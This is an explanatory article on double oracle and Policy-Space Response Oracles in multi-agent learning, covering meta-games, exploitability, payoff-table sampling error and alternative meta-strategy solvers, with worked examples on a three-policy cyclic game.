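# Building meta-games and adding best responses in multi-agent learning: double oracle, PSRO and importance-ratio payoff estimates

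## What is a meta-game, and how does the double oracle method build one?

In multi-agent learning, several agents learn in a shared environment, and how well each one does depends on what the others do. Examples include poker, StarCraft and placing cameras to detect an intruder. Double oracle and Policy-Space Response Oracles (PSRO) are closely related methods for finding strong play in such settings. Both keep a population of policies for each player. A policy is a complete rule for playing the game, often a neural network, that gives the probability of every action in every situation the player might face. Both methods treat the choice among the collected policies as a small game, called the meta-game. They solve the meta-game, train a new policy against the solution, add it to the population and repeat.

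A small game is needed because the full game, in which every player may use every possible policy, is usually far too big to write down. A player who faces just twenty separate yes-or-no decisions has more than a million deterministic policies. *Virtual Double Oracle* (Wang, Aristi Reina and Papadaki, 2026) points out that linear programming solves a two-player zero-sum game in polynomial time given the full table of results, but that nobody can enumerate that table in the intended applications.

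### Payoffs, equilibria and exploitability

The table in question is a payoff matrix. It has a row for each of player 1's policies, a column for each of player 2's, and in each cell the average result when those two policies meet. In a zero-sum game one number per cell is enough, since whatever player 1 wins player 2 loses. Take a game with three policies in which B beats A by 1, C beats B by 5 and A beats C by 1. The game is symmetric, meaning that both players have the same choices and face the same payoffs. The row player's payoffs are:

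| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | −1 | 1 |
| B | 1 | 0 | −5 |
| C | −1 | 5 | 0 |

Instead of committing to one policy, a player can use a mixed strategy, which is a probability distribution over policies from which the player draws one before each game. A mixed strategy over the policies in a population is usually called a meta-strategy. Against an opponent who plays A half the time and B half the time, C earns ½ × (−1) + ½ × 5 = 2, while B earns ½ and A loses ½. C is therefore the best response to that mixture, meaning the policy that earns the most against it. Some single policy is always among the best responses, because a mixture earns a weighted average of what its members earn, which can't exceed what the best member earns. It therefore makes sense to add policies one at a time.

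A Nash equilibrium is a set of strategies, one per player, in which no player can gain by changing only their own strategy. In the only Nash equilibrium of the A, B, C game, both players choose A with probability 5/7 and B and C with probability 1/7 each. Every policy earns 0 on average against that mixture. For instance, B wins 1 with probability 5/7 and loses 5 with probability 1/7, so its average payoff is 0.

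Exploitability measures how far a set of strategies falls short of equilibrium. It is the average, over the players, of what each could gain by switching to a best response in the full game:

$$\text{exploitability}(\sigma) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\Big(\max_{\pi_i} u_i(\pi_i,\sigma_{-i}) - u_i(\sigma)\Big)$$

Here $n$ is the number of players, $\sigma$ the strategies they currently play, $\sigma_{-i}$ the strategies of everyone except player $i$, and $u_i$ player $i$'s expected payoff. Exploitability is zero at a Nash equilibrium and positive otherwise. *Discovering Multiagent Learning Algorithms with Large Language Models* (Li, Schultz and colleagues, 2026) defines it this way. Other researchers, including Wang and colleagues, sum over players instead of averaging, so anyone comparing two-player results has to halve those sums first. In a symmetric zero-sum game where both players use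 the same mixture, each earns 0, so exploitability is what a best response earns against that mixture.

### Why the latest opponent is not enough

Training each new policy to beat a frozen copy of the previous one doesn't reliably produce a strong agent, because the policies can cycle. In the A, B, C game, the best response to A is B, the best response to B is C, and the best response to C is A again. Each new policy beats its predecessor, but the sequence repeats forever, with exploitability 1, 5, 1, 1, 5, 1 over the first six policies.

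The "beats" relation doesn't rank policies here. *A Survey on Self-play Methods in Reinforcement Learning* (2024) gives the standard definition of a transitive game: whenever X beats Y and Y beats Z, X also beats Z. Training against the latest opponent works well in transitive games, because a policy that beats the current best also beats every policy below it. In nontransitive games, an agent can improve against one opponent while getting worse against another, and *Open-ended Learning in Symmetric Zero-sum Games* (2019) describes self-play in these games as cycling through agents with no gain in overall strength.

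Such cycles also occur outside toy examples. *Digital Red Queen* (2026) used language models to evolve programs for Core War, a contest in which programs try to disable one another inside a shared computer memory. It found many triples of programs that beat one another in a circle when each program evolved against only its latest predecessor, and 77% fewer when each evolved against a history of ten. Keeping old opponents evidently helps, but a method must also decide how much weight to give each one. Double oracle uses an equilibrium to set those weights.

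### The double oracle algorithm

In *Planning in the Presence of Cost Functions Controlled by an Adversary*, McMahan, Gordon and Blum (2003) wanted to plan a robot's route past sensors that the robot could not detect. They treated the problem as a zero-sum matrix game, with a row for each deterministic route policy and a column for each way the adversary could place the sensors. If the robot knew the probability of each placement, an ordinary path-planning algorithm could quickly find its best route. A procedure like this, which takes the opponent's mixed strategy and returns a best response, is called an oracle. Their simpler algorithm had an oracle only for the robot and kept every sensor placement in the matrix. But two sensors and 100 possible locations give 4,950 placements, and storing the costs for all of them was impractical. So they gave the adversary an oracle too, which is why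 the method is called double oracle.

They wrote the algorithm in terms of costs. In terms of payoffs, let $V(p,q)$ be what player 1 earns on average when player 1 plays the mixture $p$ and player 2 plays $q$, and let the value of the game be what player 1 earns at equilibrium. The steps are:

1. Start each player's population with one arbitrary policy.
2. Solve the meta-game in which both players may use only the policies in their populations. This gives a restricted equilibrium, with a mixture $p$ for player 1 and a mixture $q$ for player 2.
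3. Find player 1's best response $r$ to $q$ among all the policies in the full game. Player 1 can't earn more than $V(r,q)$ against $q$, so the value of the full game is at most $V(r,q)$.
4. Find player 2's best response $c$ to $p$ in the same way. Player 1 can secure at least $V(p,c)$ by playing $p$, so the value is at least $V(p,c)$.
5. If $r$ and $c$ are both in the populations already, stop. Otherwise add them and go back to step 2.

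The difference between the two bounds, $V(r,q) - V(p,c)$, measures progress. It is the sum of what the two players could gain by deviating from the current restricted equilibrium, so half of it is that equilibrium's exploitability. McMahan and colleagues found it more convenient to stop once the difference fell below a chosen tolerance than to wait for exact convergence.

The double oracle algorithm is proven to stop at a Nash equilibrium of the full game if the game is finite and the payoffs, restricted-game equilibria and best responses are all exact.

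The double oracle method stops because every round except the last adds at least one new policy to at least one population. The two populations start with two policies between them and can never hold more than $n + m$, where $n$ and $m are the numbers of policies that players 1 and 2 have in the full game, so there can be at most $n + m - 1$ rounds.

To see that it stops in the right place, consider the last round. Player 1's best response $r$ was already in the population. Because $p$ and $q$ form an equilibrium of the meta-game, no policy in player 1's population earns more against $q$ than $p$ does, so $V(r,q) \le V(p,q)$. But $r$ is also the best policy in the full game against $q$, so $V(r,q) \ge V(p,q)$. The two must be equal, which means that nothing in the full game improves on $p$ against $q$. The same reasoning with the players swapped shows that nothing improves on $q$ against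 $p$. Neither player can gain by deviating, and that is a Nash equilibrium. (This part of the argument never uses the zero-sum assumption. The bounds on the value do, and so does the easy solution of the meta-game by linear programming.)

Here is how the algorithm runs on the A, B, C game when both players start from A. By symmetry, their populations stay identical, so one list describes both.

| Round | Population | Restricted equilibrium | Best response in the full game | Exploitability |
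|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | A | B, earning 1 | 1 |
| 2 | A, B | B | C, earning 5 | 5 |
| 3 | A, B, C | A 5/7, B 1/7, C 1/7 | no policy earns more than 0 | 0 |

In round 2 the restricted equilibrium drops A, because B does better than A against both A and B. Both players then play only B, which C exploits, so exploitability rises from 1 to 5. The algorithm reaches the exact equilibrium one round later, but stopping after round 2 would give a worse answer than stopping after round 1. The proof doesn't rule this out, since it concerns only the final round. The population still contains every strategy it had in round 1, but the restricted equilibrium selects a more exploitable mixture from it.

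The stopping rule also matters. According to *Games Over Observation Spaces in Multi-Agent Capture the Flag* (2026), implementations commonly stop when the equilibrium payoff of the meta-game changes by less than a threshold from one round to the next. In a symmetric zero-sum game that payoff is 0 in every round, so this rule would stop the A, B, C run in round 2, at B, with exploitability 5. The gap between the two bounds is a much safer test, at least when the best responses are exact.

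The limit of $n + m - 1$ rounds is little help when $n$ is in the millions, so the method relies on most policies never having to enter the meta-game. In the robot problem, it can ignore routes that loop or wander far out of the way. Equilibria can also be small: on one map with 32 possible sensor placements, the adversary chose among just four of them 99% of the time. On a grid of 135 by 113 cells with 92 placements, McMahan and colleagues solved the game in 18.3 seconds and 30 rounds, while linear programming on the whole problem took 8,713 seconds. That gap overstates the method's advantage because the linear-programming software was running short of memory. On a smaller grid with 328 placements, the method was about twelve times faster, taking 8.4 seconds against 104.2.

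In the worst case, though, double oracle can take a number of rounds exponential in the size of the game. In *Exponential Lower Bounds on the Double Oracle Algorithm in Zero-Sum Games*, Zhang and Sandholm (2024) built a game in which two players each pick a number from 0 to $n-1$. The higher number wins 1 point, or 2 points if it is higher by exactly one. The only equilibrium is for both to pick the top number. Double oracle gets there one step at a time, because the best response is never more than one above the highest number so far. If the players instead enter their numbers in binary, bit by bit, a game with a number of states proportional to $k$ contains $2^k$ numbers, and from a random start the expected number of rounds also grows like $2^k$. The restricted equilibria and best responses are unique in every round, so better tie-breaking wouldn't help. Zhang and Sandholm add that in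 practice the algorithm tends to reach strong play within tens or hundreds of rounds, even in games far too large to enumerate, but this is not guaranteed.

### PSRO: the same loop with learned policies

The original double oracle method needs a payoff matrix that someone can compute and an oracle that always finds the best response. Neither exists for a video game or a long card game. *A Unified Game-Theoretic Approach to Multiagent Reinforcement Learning* (Lanctot, Zambaldi and colleagues, 2017) introduced PSRO, which keeps the loop but relaxes both requirements. A move in PSRO's meta-game is the choice of an entire policy, typically a neural network, and each player starts with a single policy that acts at random. Each round runs as follows.

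The program trains a new policy for each player in turn while holding the other players' meta-strategies fixed. Before every training game it draws one policy for each opponent from those meta-strategies. The learner plays against them and adjusts its own network by reinforcement learning, which is trial and error guided by rewards. Because the opponents' meta-strategies are fixed, the learner faces an ordinary single-agent problem, and any reinforcement learning algorithm will do. The finished policy joins the population. The program then plays out the combinations of policies it has not yet tried and enters the average results in the payoff table. A meta-strategy solver, which is any rule for turning the table into a meta-strategy, sets the opponents for the next round. With $K$ policies for each of $n$ players the table has $K^n$ entries, so it grows quickly when there are more than two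 players.

The survey *Policy Space Response Oracles* (Bighashdel, Wang and colleagues, 2024) lists three ways PSRO generalises double oracle: the solver need not compute a Nash equilibrium, the response may come from any approximate method, and the payoffs are estimated from simulation. The survey also distinguishes a restricted game, which limits the players' choices but has exact payoffs, from an empirical game or meta-game, which has estimated payoffs. Most papers use the terms interchangeably.

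Each of these relaxations removes a premise of the convergence proof. Simulated payoffs have sampling error, a learned response may fall short of the best one, and a solver that doesn't look for an equilibrium may not end at one. Bighashdel and colleagues write that PSRO with a Nash solver still converges in a finite game, given enough rounds, as long as the oracle has some chance of finding an improving deviation whenever one exists. A real run has time for only a limited number of rounds. The capture-the-flag game in *Games Over Observation Spaces in Multi-Agent Capture the Flag*, where one player chooses a visibility profile and the other an attacking policy, is typical. One of its two oracles is approximate, and the result is an approximate equilibrium of the estimated game.

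Lanctot and colleagues wanted mixtures of opponents for a reason that has little to do with cycles: two agents that learn side by side may each fit their play to the other's habits. They tested this in a laser-tag game by training pairs of agents in separate runs, then swapping partners between runs. The runs differed only in their random seed, yet the agents lost 34.2% of their reward after the swap on a small map and 71.7% on the largest. With a parallel version of PSRO, the losses fell to 5.5% and 15.0%.

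Because the loop works with any solver, it also includes several older algorithms as special cases. They differ in how the solver distributes weight over the strategies.

| Meta-strategy that the new policy trains against | Resulting algorithm |
|---|---|
| All weight on the most recent finished policy | Iterated best response, or self-play against a frozen copy |
| All weight on the opponent's policy still in training | Independent reinforcement learning, or self-play against a live opponent |
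| Equal weight on every past response | Fictitious play |
| Nash equilibrium of the meta-game, with two players | Double oracle |

Iterated best response cycles through A, B and C. In fictitious play, which George Brown proposed in 1951, each player responds to the frequencies of the opponent's past choices. Equal weights on the population reproduce fictitious play only if a response that comes up twice counts twice. After A, B and C have each appeared once, the best response to the even mixture is C again, which earns 4/3. If the population excludes duplicates, it stops changing and exploitability stays at 4/3. If the second C counts, the weights become 1/4, 1/4 and 1/2, and over the next rounds exploitability falls to 1 and then to 4/5.

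Wang, Ma and Wellman (2022), in *Evaluating Strategy Exploration in Empirical Game-Theoretic Analysis*, give a similar example, in which a round of fictitious play adds no new strategy and only raises the weight of an old one from 1/2 to 2/3. They also observe that the latest-policy and equal-weight solvers make no real use of the meta-game, since both compute their weights from the list of policies alone, whatever the payoffs are. A Nash solver computes its weights from the payoffs, so it can solve the A, B, C game in three rounds, but errors in the payoff table can change its weights. The 2017 paper had already proposed several alternatives to Nash.

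### The older practice of empirical games

Researchers were building meta-games from simulations before PSRO, mostly to study markets. Wellman, Tuyls and Greenwald (2024), in *Empirical Game Theoretic Analysis*, trace the earliest published example they can find to William Walsh's 2001 dissertation, which used simulation to estimate payoffs among a few hand-written bidding strategies and then looked for approximate equilibria among them. Walsh and colleagues at IBM soon did the same for pricing and bidding games with up to twenty agents and three strategies, and a group at the University of Michigan developed the approach over the following two decades. At first people wrote the strategies by hand, so the analysis covered only strategies they had thought of. In 2006 Phelps and colleagues used genetic search to generate new strategies against the current equilibrium. In 2009 Schvartzman and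 Wellman used reinforcement learning for the same purpose, and their learned strategies outperformed the hand-written ones in several trading games. Their method was double oracle with a learned response, about eight years before PSRO added deep networks and a choice of solvers.

*Code-Space Response Oracles* (Hennes, Li and colleagues, 2026) changes the response step again by having a language model write each new policy as a program. The prompt contains the rules of the game and, for each opponent with positive probability in the current equilibrium, its source code or a plain-language summary. The games are symmetric, so both players share a single population, as in the A, B, C example. The rest of the loop is the same as in 2017. It fills in the payoff table, solves for an equilibrium, requests a response and adds it to the population.

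## How are meta-game payoffs measured, and how much error can they carry?

PSRO estimates each entry of its payoff table from many games, because card deals and the policies' random choices change the outcome from one game to the next. In a small game, a program can instead follow every branch of the game tree and get the exact average, but larger games require sampling. *Self-Play PSRO* (McAleer, Wang and colleagues, 2022) computed exact payoffs for four games with fewer than 20,000 states each.

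### How many entries does a new policy add?

Finished policies don't change, so old entries in the payoff table stay valid. When both players go from $k$ policies to $k+1$, the table grows from $k^2$ to $(k+1)^2$ entries, an increase of $2k+1$. Each player's new policy meets the opponent's $k$ old policies, and the two new policies meet each other. Going from 19 policies a side to 20 takes 39 new entries. In a symmetric zero-sum game with one shared population, only $k$ new entries have to be measured, because the result of X against Y also gives the result of Y against X, and a policy earns 0 on average against itself.

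These evaluation games can take more computation than any other part of the loop. *Efficient Nash Equilibrium Computation for Cybersecurity Games* (2026), which uses PSRO for a contest between a network's defender and an attacker, describes solving the meta-game as taking almost no computation and training a response as a bounded run, while filling the payoff table requires a batch of games for every cell.

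The payoff table grows much faster with more players. If each of $n$ players adds one policy to an existing $k$, the table gains $(k+1)^n - k^n$ entries. *Simulation-Free PSRO* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of four players who go from nine policies each to ten. That adds 3,439 combinations, or 3.44 million games at 1,000 games each, whereas training one response usually takes around 10,000 games. If the players are interchangeable, only the number of players using each policy matters, so the ten-policy table has 715 distinct combinations instead of 10,000, and 220 of them involve the new policy. But as Wellman and colleagues point out, the count still grows exponentially in the number of players or the number of policies, whichever is smaller.

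### From payoff errors to equilibrium errors

If every entry of the estimated table is within $e$ of the true payoff, then an equilibrium of the estimated game is a $2e$-equilibrium of the true game over the same policies, meaning that no player can gain more than $2e$ by switching to another policy in their population. Tuyls, Perolat and colleagues (2018) proved this in *A Generalised Method for Empirical Game Theoretic Analysis*.

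The proof is short. Write $u_i$ for player $i$'s true payoffs, $\hat u_i$ for the estimates and $\sigma$ for an equilibrium of the estimated game. The payoff of a mixture is a weighted average of table entries, so its error is at most $e$ too. For any policy $\pi_i$ in player $i$'s population,

$$u_i(\pi_i,\sigma_{-i}) \;\le\; \hat u_i(\pi_i,\sigma_{-i}) + e \;\le\; \hat u_i(\sigma) + e \;\le\; u_i(\sigma) + 2e.$$

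The first and last steps use the error limit. The middle step holds because $\sigma$ is an equilibrium of the estimated game, so no player can gain by switching strategies in that game. If the solver is approximate and a player could still gain up to $\gamma$ by switching in the estimated game, the limit becomes $2e + \gamma$.

For two-player zero-sum games, the bound on the players' average gain from deviating is half as large. Let $\hat v$ be the value of the estimated game. No policy of player 1 has a true payoff above $\hat v + e$ against player 2's mixture, and no policy of player 2 can hold the true payoff of player 1's mixture below $\hat v - e$. The two players' gains from deviating therefore add up to at most $2e$, so their average is at most $e$.

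All of this applies only to policies already in the population. In round 2 of the A, B, C run, C earns 5 against the equilibrium even if the table for A and B is perfectly accurate ($e = 0$). The guarantee extends to the full game only if the population contains each player's true best response to $\sigma$. Konicki, Chakraborty and Wellman (2022), in *Exploiting Extensive-Form Structure in Empirical Game-Theoretic Analysis*, rely on this condition when they apply the bound at the end of a run, after exact best responses have stopped adding policies.

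Table errors can also end a run too early. Suppose B truly beats A by 1, but the estimated table shows A narrowly beating B, an error of just over 1. The estimated equilibrium then puts all its weight on A instead of B. An exact oracle returns B, which is already in the population, so the run stops at A with exploitability 1, almost exactly the maximum under the zero-sum bound. In this case, comparing the training results with the table would reveal the mistake, because B beats A in training but loses to A in the table.

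### How many games are enough?

Hoeffding's inequality limits how far an average of independent samples is likely to stray from the true mean. If each game's payoff lies in a range of width $R$, the average of $m$ games misses by $e$ or more with probability at most $2\exp(-2me^2/R^2)$. With $N$ entries, the chance that at least one misses is at most $N$ times that. To keep this chance below $\delta$, the program needs

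$$m \;\ge\; \frac{R^2}{2e^2}\,\ln\frac{2N}{\delta}$$

games per entry. Take payoffs between −1 and 1, so that $R = 2$, and 20 policies a side, so that $N = 400$. For an error of at most 0.05 on all 400 entries with 95% confidence, $m$ must be at least $800 \times \ln 16{,}000$, or about 7,750 games. The whole table then takes 3.1 million. Other cases at the same confidence are:

| Policies per player | Largest error allowed | Games per entry | Games in all |
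|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.1 | 1,940 | 0.8 million |
| 20 | 0.05 | 7,750 | 3.1 million |
| 20 | 0.025 | 31,000 | 12.4 million |
| 40 | 0.05 | 8,850 | 14.2 million |

Halving the error quadruples the cost. Doubling the population barely changes the games needed per entry, but there are four times as many entries.

In their neural-network experiments, McAleer and colleagues used 3,000 games per pairing to fill in PSRO's payoff table. With payoffs between −1 and 1, that many games can estimate a single entry to within 0.05 of its true value at 95% confidence, but the bound grows to about 0.08 if it must hold for all 400 entries at once. They did not count these games when they compared PSRO with two methods that need no table, so the comparison favored PSRO.

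Studies have sometimes used far fewer games than these figures. Tuyls and colleagues examined a small table that PSRO had produced for Leduc poker, a simplified six-card game, using 100 games per entry. Payoffs in Leduc run from −13 to 13, and the number of games needed grows with the square of that range. Guaranteeing an error below 0.05 with 95% confidence would have taken 886,000 games per entry. With 100 games, the same formula guarantees only an error below about 4.7, and no payoff in the table exceeds 6.1 in absolute value. They also analysed three versions of the Go program AlphaGo using 63 to 133 recorded games per pairing, which was enough to guarantee errors below 0.15 in win probability with only 78% confidence.

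These are worst-case guarantees, and the real error is often much smaller. Hoeffding's inequality uses only the range of the payoffs. Wellman and colleagues describe Bennett's inequality as an alternative that also uses the variance of the payoffs. If one policy wins 97.5% of its games against another, the variance is about 0.1 instead of the maximum of 1, and that entry needs about 1,000 games instead of 7,750. However, Bennett's inequality requires the variance to be known or estimated.

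Bootstrapping estimates the uncertainty after the games have been played. Many times over, the program redraws each entry's results at random from the recorded ones, with repeats allowed, and calculates how much a player could gain in the rebuilt table by deviating from the original equilibrium. In one auction example from Wellman and colleagues, with 20 games per entry, the advance guarantee on payoff error was 5.63, too loose to be useful. Bootstrapping put the possible gain from deviating at 0.24 on average and below 0.72 with 95% confidence, while the true gain was 0.01. However, bootstrapping doesn't provide a guarantee, and like the lemma, it covers only the policies in the table.

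### Playing fewer games

Some payoff entries need fewer games than others. *Learning Equilibria of Simulation-Based Games* (2019) compares global sampling, which plays the same number of games for every entry, with progressive sampling, which works in batches and drops some entries along the way. After each batch, the program recalculates its error bounds and, as *Regret Pruning for Learning Equilibria in Simulation-Based Games* (2022) explains, stops sampling the entries it has already estimated well enough for its purpose. If the purpose is to find an equilibrium, these include entries that almost certainly can't affect one.

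That last test needs care when the equilibrium is mixed. In the A, B, C game, none of the nine pairings is an equilibrium by itself, but the equilibrium mixture depends on all of them. The program can safely drop a policy once the error bounds show that another policy does better against every opponent, because no equilibrium gives the worse policy any weight. The ideal allocation of samples depends on the payoffs, so nobody can work it out in advance for a table of any size. *Instance-dependent Sample Complexity Bounds for Zero-sum Matrix Games* (2023) shows how the number of samples needed depends on the game, but gives a complete answer only when each side has two policies. One obstacle in larger games is that the policies the equilibrium will use aren't known beforehand.

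Checking a proposed equilibrium can take fewer payoff entries than finding an exact one. Suppose each player has 20 policies and the proposed mixtures use three each. The program needs the payoffs of all 20 of player 1's policies against player 2's three, and of all 20 of player 2's against player 1's three, which makes 111 of the 400 entries. Finding an exact equilibrium can require every entry, according to Wellman and colleagues. With $k$ policies per player and payoffs between 0 and 1, $2k-1$ entries are enough to find a very rough equilibrium, in which a player might still gain 0.5 by switching policies.

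A program can also estimate missing payoff entries from the ones it has. Wellman and colleagues tried this in an auction game where strategies differ only in the fraction of an item's value that the bidder offers. They averaged the payoffs for fractions of 0.3 and 0.5 to predict the payoff for 0.4 and got 47.85, compared with 50.48 from 10,000 simulated games. Neural-network policies are harder to interpolate because they usually differ in more than one number.

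How to estimate a missing payoff depends on whether the learner can still play the missing games. *Polylogarithmic Nash Regret in Matrix Games with Bandit Feedback* (2026) considers a learner that can. Its algorithm assigns the highest possible payoff to every pairing with too few observations, which makes the pairing attractive until the learner has tried it often enough to correct the estimate. With a fixed dataset, this optimism would be dangerous because no new games could correct it. Wellman and colleagues cite a 2025 method by Shao and others that instead favours equilibria that the available data support well.

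Correcting for luck also reduces the number of games needed. In a simulated supply-chain contest where each game took seven hours of processor time, much of the noise came from swings in consumer demand. Researchers estimated how payoffs varied with demand and adjusted each result for how favourable its demand had been, which cut the simulation needed by up to half. The program can also reuse old games in place of new ones if it reweights them by importance ratios.

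### Using the game tree

An ordinary payoff table keeps only the final score of each game. But different pairs of policies often reach the same situations, so a game between one pair can provide information about another. Konicki and colleagues use this overlap in tree-exploiting empirical game-theoretic analysis, which keeps a simplified game tree. The method estimates the average payoff at each end point of the tree and the probability of each outcome of each chance event. Each estimate pools data from every game that reached that point in the tree, whichever policies were playing. The method then calculates the payoff for a pair of policies from these estimates.

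In their example, player 1 acts, a chance event has outcome A or B (unrelated to the earlier policies A and B), and player 2 responds. Over ten games between two policies, player 1 averages 95.9, which is what an ordinary table would record. Outcome A occurred in six of those games, with an average payoff of 97.5, and outcome B in four, with an average of 93.5. In ten more games, player 1 used the same policy against a different opponent, and A occurred five times. Because player 1's action is the same in both sets, the chance of A is also the same, and pooling the sets gives an estimate of 11/20, or 0.55. The new payoff estimate is 0.55 × 97.5 + 0.45 × 93.5 = 95.7.

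Konicki and colleagues prove that both methods give the right answer on average. They derive an error bound for the tree method that is $1/\sqrt{s}$ times the bound for the ordinary table, where $s$ is the number of pairings whose games share the first step of a path through the tree. With four such pairings the bound halves, as it would with four times as many games. This seems to overstate the actual benefit, because pairings may share a chance event without sharing what follows. In the example, the second set of games improved only the estimate for the chance event, and the averages of 97.5 and 93.5 still come from six and four games, respectively.

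The experiments are more persuasive. Konicki and colleagues tested three artificial games, the largest with 3,652 distinguishable situations per player, and repeated each test from 25 random starting policies. With the same simulation budget, the tree method estimated payoffs more accurately than the ordinary table in all three games, and including more chance events in the tree reduced the error further. In the largest game, the table's estimates got worse as the population grew, because the same budget had to cover more pairings, but the tree's estimates did not. PSRO with the tree model also took fewer rounds than PSRO with the table, and its final solutions were at least as close to equilibrium in the full game.

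This requires fewer simulated games, but not necessarily less time. In the middle-sized game, PSRO with an ordinary table finished within six minutes, while the tree version took between three minutes and five hours, depending on the solver. The tree version also needs a simulator that reports the chance events and a person to decide which of them belong in the tree. Learned policies must also fit into that tree. *Policy Abstraction and Nash Refinement in Tree-Exploiting PSRO* (2025) handles this by keeping two descriptions of the game, one of which is a simplified tree for the solver.

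### Simulation-Free PSRO

Liu and colleagues remove the separate evaluation games and instead record how the learner does against each opponent while it trains. Some earlier methods already worked without a payoff table by adjusting the mixture of opponents during training. Liu and colleagues add a "dynamic window", which caps the population at a fixed size, 30 in their main experiments. With a fixed number of training games, a smaller population means more games against each opponent.

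Once the window is full, every new policy pushes out an old one:

1. The program takes the new policy's average training result against each policy in the window and adds a row to a rough payoff table. The matching column is the same numbers with the signs reversed.
2. It finds an equilibrium of this table and puts the policies with positive probability in a first group. It sets them aside, solves the game among the rest to get a second group, and continues until no policy is left.
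3. From the last group, it removes the policy with the lowest equilibrium probability.

The results in step 1 are somewhat out of date because the learner was still improving when it produced them. Liu and colleagues argue that the results only need to be good enough to identify a weak policy.

Removing the policy with the worst average result would be a mistake, because that policy may exploit the equilibrium of those that remain. In the A, B, C game, B has the worst average, −4/3. Without B, A beats C, so the equilibrium is A alone, which B exploits. If the population also held a policy D that lost to all three, the grouping would put A, B and C in the first group and D in the last, so D would be removed.

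The experiments covered Leduc poker and two- and three-player versions of Goofspiel, a card game of simultaneous bids. Standard PSRO took 2.58 times as long as the window method in Leduc poker, 1.81 times as long in two-player Goofspiel and 6.23 times as long in three-player Goofspiel. The window method also had the lowest exploitability in both two-player games, though only slightly lower than the best rival's in Leduc poker. Exploitability required too much computation with three players, so Liu and colleagues compared skill ratings instead, and the window method again ranked first. Removing policies at random or removing the size limit made the results in Leduc poker significantly worse, and a window of 5 did much worse than one of 30.

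The window worked best with a training bonus for behaving differently from earlier policies in Leduc poker, and with a mixture adjusted during training in Goofspiel. Neither addition helped in the other game.

Liu and colleagues also offer a proof that PSRO with a capped population converges if it removes only policies with zero equilibrium probability. The proof fails for zero-sum games because it measures progress by the sum of the players' equilibrium payoffs, which is always 0 in such games. The A, B, C game with a cap of two is a counterexample, even with exact payoffs and exact best responses. From A and B, the equilibrium is B and the best response is C, so PSRO removes A. From B and C, the equilibrium is C and the best response is A, so it removes B. From C and A, the equilibrium is A and the best response is B, so it removes C and returns to A and B. A larger cap makes such loops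 less likely but doesn't rule them out.

Liu and colleagues scored every method on the Nash equilibrium of its final population, which a method without evaluation games can't compute accurately. The exploitability results therefore show that the window collects good policies, but they don't show that its rough table is good enough to choose what to play after training. One remedy is to fill in the table once, when training ends. With 30 policies a side and 3,000 games per pairing, that would take 2.7 million games, while ordinary PSRO with 100 policies a side would need 30 million.

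## Which opponents should the next policy be trained against?

Double oracle trains each new policy against the Nash equilibrium of the meta-game, but training against other mixtures of opponents can produce more useful policies in a run of limited length.

The equilibrium has two weaknesses as a training target. It is computed only from policies already found, so round 2 of the A, B, C run settled on B just before C was found. It may also contain very few opponents. The learner in that round never trained against A, and the policy it found, C, loses to A. Lanctot and colleagues gave this kind of overfitting as a reason to try other solvers.

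### Uniform mixing and replicator dynamics

The simplest alternative, uniform mixing, gives every policy in the population the same weight, so the learner trains against every opponent, including very weak ones. Suppose the A, B, C game had a fourth policy, D, that loses to each of the others by 20. With a population of A, B and D, a third of the training games would be against D.

Projected replicator dynamics, which Lanctot and colleagues introduced with PSRO, is a compromise between uniform mixing and equilibrium. Replicator dynamics is a model from evolutionary biology in which strategies that earn more than average become more common. Let $x_k$ be the probability of a player's policy $k$, $u_k$ what that policy earns against the opponent's current mixture, and $\bar u$ what the player's whole mixture earns. Each update is

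$$x \leftarrow P\big(x + \alpha\,\dot x\big), \qquad \dot x_k = x_k\,(u_k - \bar u).$$

Here $\alpha$ is a small step size. The projection $P$ moves the result to the nearest distribution in which each of the player's $K$ policies has probability at least $\gamma/K$, where $\gamma$ sets the amount of exploration. With two policies, A and B, the distribution would move towards B alone without the projection, but with $\gamma = 0.1$, A keeps a probability of 5%.

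Regularised replicator dynamics, which Yongzhao Wang and Michael Wellman proposed in 2023, runs the ordinary replicator update with no minimum probability and stops early, once no player could gain more than a threshold $\lambda$ by switching to another policy in the meta-game. With A and B, the possible gain equals A's share, so a threshold of 0.1 leaves A with 10%. The two methods differ more when D is present. The projected version guarantees D the same minimum as A, but in the regularised version D loses so heavily that its share falls almost to zero before the process stops.

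No solver is best throughout a run. In *Self-adaptive PSRO*, Li, Li and colleagues (2024) compared uniform mixing, projected replicator dynamics and alpha-Rank (which ranks policies by an evolutionary process) on two-player zero-sum matrix games. Uniform mixing did best early on but levelled off at a high exploitability. Switching solvers partway through worked better than keeping one, so they trained a Transformer to set the weights of several solvers in each round.

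### Why score a population with a different solver?

A training mixture should lead the learner to a useful new policy, while the final mixture should be hard to exploit. One solver may not be good at producing both, so comparisons between solvers can be misleading if each run is scored with its own solver.

Wang and colleagues demonstrate this in *Evaluating Strategy Exploration in Empirical Game-Theoretic Analysis* with a symmetric game of three policies, here called X, Y and Z. Y beats X by 0.1, Z beats X by 3 and Y beats Z by 2. Both runs below start from X. The uniform run counts a repeated response twice, as fictitious play does.

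| Round | Policies in uniform run | Exploitability of its uniform mixture | Exploitability of its Nash mixture | Policies in Nash run | Exploitability of its Nash mixture |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | X | 3 | 3 | X | 3 |
| 2 | X, Z | 1.5 | 2 | X, Z | 2 |
| 3 | X, Z, Z | 1.37 | 2 | X, Y, Z | 0 |

If each run is scored with its own solver, the uniform run appears to lead in round 2, by 1.5 to 2, even though both runs have found the same policies. Its score improves again in round 3, although it has found nothing new. Wang and colleagues report that much earlier work made this kind of comparison, as did the published code in OpenSpiel, a widely used library of games. They recommend scoring every run with the same solver, whichever solver chose the training opponents.

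Even a shared solver measures only the mixture it happens to select. Population exploitability is the lowest exploitability that any mixture of the population's policies can reach:

$$\text{PE}(\Pi) = \min_{\sigma \in \Delta(\Pi)} \text{exploitability}(\sigma),$$

where $\Delta(\Pi)$ is the set of all mixtures over the population $\Pi$. It can't rise when the population grows, because the old mixtures are all still available, and it reaches zero exactly when the population can reproduce an equilibrium of the full game. In the A, B, C run it goes 1, 5/7, 0, without the restricted equilibrium's jump in round 2, because a mixture of 5/7 A and 2/7 B is much safer than B alone.

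The drawback is cost. Checking a single mixture requires a best response from the full game, and the search has to compare many mixtures.

### Does diversity help?

Another approach is to reward policies that differ from those already in the population. Most early diversity measures used the payoff table. A policy's row in the table is a point with one coordinate for each opponent, and mixing policies fills in the space between their points. Researchers call the resulting region the gamescape. For A and B, it is the line segment between (0, −1) and (1, 0).

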